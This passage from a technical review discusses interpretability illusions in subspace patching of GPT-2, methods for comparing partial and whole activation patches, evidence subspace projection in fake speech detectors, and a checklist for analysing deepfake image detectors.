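Makelov and colleagues argue that this also happens in real language models. They studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence about two named people with the name that hasn't been repeated. In one of its MLP layers, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work indicated that this layer contributed very little to the task. They don't reject subspace patching in general, because they also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that passed further tests.

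Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say such effects are facts about how networks represent information. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. In their replication, patching the direction in the small network produced the intended answer only 4% of the time, against 70% for a direction in the model's main stream of activity. They consider the 4% a failure to find the information, not a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the difference between the scores of the two names, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer.

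Wu and colleagues' mathematical counterexample is less convincing. The test for an illusion keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the output and checks whether patching still works. They apply it to a network with hidden features $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, and to the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which both sides consider sound. When they patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$, the full direction gives an output of 5, but the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives only 1.8. However, projection requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. After rescaling, it also gives 5, so the sound direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vectors, but state that this would make the discrepancy larger.

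The dispute over the word matters less to a developer than knowing what the unedited network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each partial patch with a patch of the whole state. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two feature vectors and $P$ projects onto a subspace, a linear head gives

$$h \cdot \Delta = h \cdot P\Delta + h \cdot (I - P)\Delta.$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the two-feature network, $v$ contributes 1 and the rest contributes −1, so the whole patch has an effect of 0. For networks with nonlinear layers, the equation holds approximately for small changes.

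In one of their tests, a direction trained to change a language model's judgement of film reviews had three times the effect of replacing the model's entire final state. Most of the excess across their experiments disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole state instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The probe in S³ should be less prone to exaggerated effects because its training doesn't take the effect of suppression into account, but choosing $r$, $\alpha$ and $\rho$ by AUC does reward a larger effect.

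Even an ordinary probe can produce a misleading direction, though. In the lighting example, the probe pointed along $(1, -0.8)$ although the programs differed only on the first feature. Suppose the head uses only the second feature, so it ignores the difference between programs completely. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the score from $z_2$ to

$$0.49\,z_1 + 0.61\,z_2.$$

The two programs had the same average score before the edit and now differ by 0.49. The edit made the detector depend on the program, but someone who saw only that its decisions changed might conclude that it had already relied on the program.

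DF40 pairs each fake with its source image, which makes the comparison with the whole state easy. A developer can replace the fake's component in $S$ with the source's, separately replace the entire feature vector, and compare the two changes in score. If the first change is larger than the second, or has the opposite sign, then the effects of $S$ and the rest of the features partly cancel, and editing $S$ alone is a poor guide to how the intact detector behaves.

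### Evidence Subspace Projection

Knowing that a detector uses $S$ would not tell us what the directions in $S$ represent. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, address a similar question for fake speech by measuring how much the difference between real and fake audio overlaps with labelled properties such as silence, the speaker's gender and the type of attack. They studied XLSR and HuBERT, two networks pretrained on unlabelled speech.

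The method works with patterns of neuron activity instead of feature vectors. For each label, it records how broadly each neuron responds across the different sounds in the audio. Subtracting the average pattern of the other labels in the same group gives a contrast vector for that label. The contrast between fake and real, scaled to length 1, is the decision vector $\hat r$. SVD of the contrasts within another group, such as all attack types, gives an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the subspace they span. The overlap is

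$$E = |Q^\top \hat r|^2,$$

which is 0 if the decision vector is at right angles to the subspace and 1 if it lies inside it. Larger subspaces capture more by construction, so Xiao and colleagues divide $E$ by the effective rank, which is about 2 for two equally strong directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

Fake speech detectors are known to use silence at the start and end of recordings as a shortcut. On the test set of ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of fake speech, the adjusted overlap with silence was 14.1% for XLSR and 13.0% for HuBERT before any training on fakes. On In-the-Wild, a collection of fakes from the internet, it was at most 0.5%. Fine-tuning XLSR on ASVspoof 2019 raised the overlap on that test set to 30.0%. Gender had an overlap of at most 1.4% in any dataset before fine-tuning. The silence results agree with earlier findings that detectors do worse on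 recordings with the silence trimmed, which gives the method some support.

The decision vector describes how neuron activity differs between real and fake recordings. It isn't the detector's head, and even a pretrained network that has never classified fakes has one. If the fakes in a dataset contain less silence, the overlap will be high whether or not a detector later uses silence. Trimming the recordings tests whether the detector uses silence, while the overlap only suggests what to trim. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

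The results for attack types are the most relevant to S³ because, like its probe, they use contrasts only between fakes. On the newer ASVspoof 5 dataset, the adjusted overlap was 19.2% for XLSR and 29.6% for HuBERT. Xiao and colleagues found that synthetic speech resembled real speech more than the other attacks did, so the contrast between attacks pointed partly towards real speech. A transferable cue of uneven strength, like the one discussed earlier, would produce the same kind of overlap in a deepfake detector.

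An image version could replace the decision vector with the head's weights $h$ and build subspaces for the forgery program, blending, compression, lighting and identity. Comparing these with $S$ would help a developer work out what the leading method direction measures. The labels would have to come from controlled edits, such as those used to make self-blended images, which isolate blending.

### Checks for applying the technique

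1. **Separate the data.** Set aside several forgery programs for choosing $r$, $\alpha$ and $\rho$, and others for the final test. Use different source videos for fitting and testing.
2. **Test the probe.** Train it on fakes only, from several random starting points. Report its accuracy on new videos and on a control task with random labels, and check that the leading directions agree between runs.
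3. **Prepare the weights.** Put the features on a common scale, centre the columns of $W$ and report all the singular values. Compare the resulting subspace with the one from differences between class means.
4. **Measure the overlap with the task.** Calculate the share of the head in $S$, and how much $S$ contributes to the score gap between real images and fakes from held-out programs. Keep directions that help on several of these programs.
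5. **Compare partial and whole replacements.** Swap the component in $S$ between paired real and fake images, then swap the whole feature vector.
6. **Confirm the removal.** Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the suppressed features and compare their accuracy with chance.
7. **Run matched controls.** Suppress random, high-variance and head-matched subspaces of the same rank. For NAE, switch off neurons with similar decision scores and vector lengths.
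8. **Repeat the whole procedure.** Train several detectors with different random seeds, report the AUC for each held-out program, and recheck the cut-off between real and fake after suppression.
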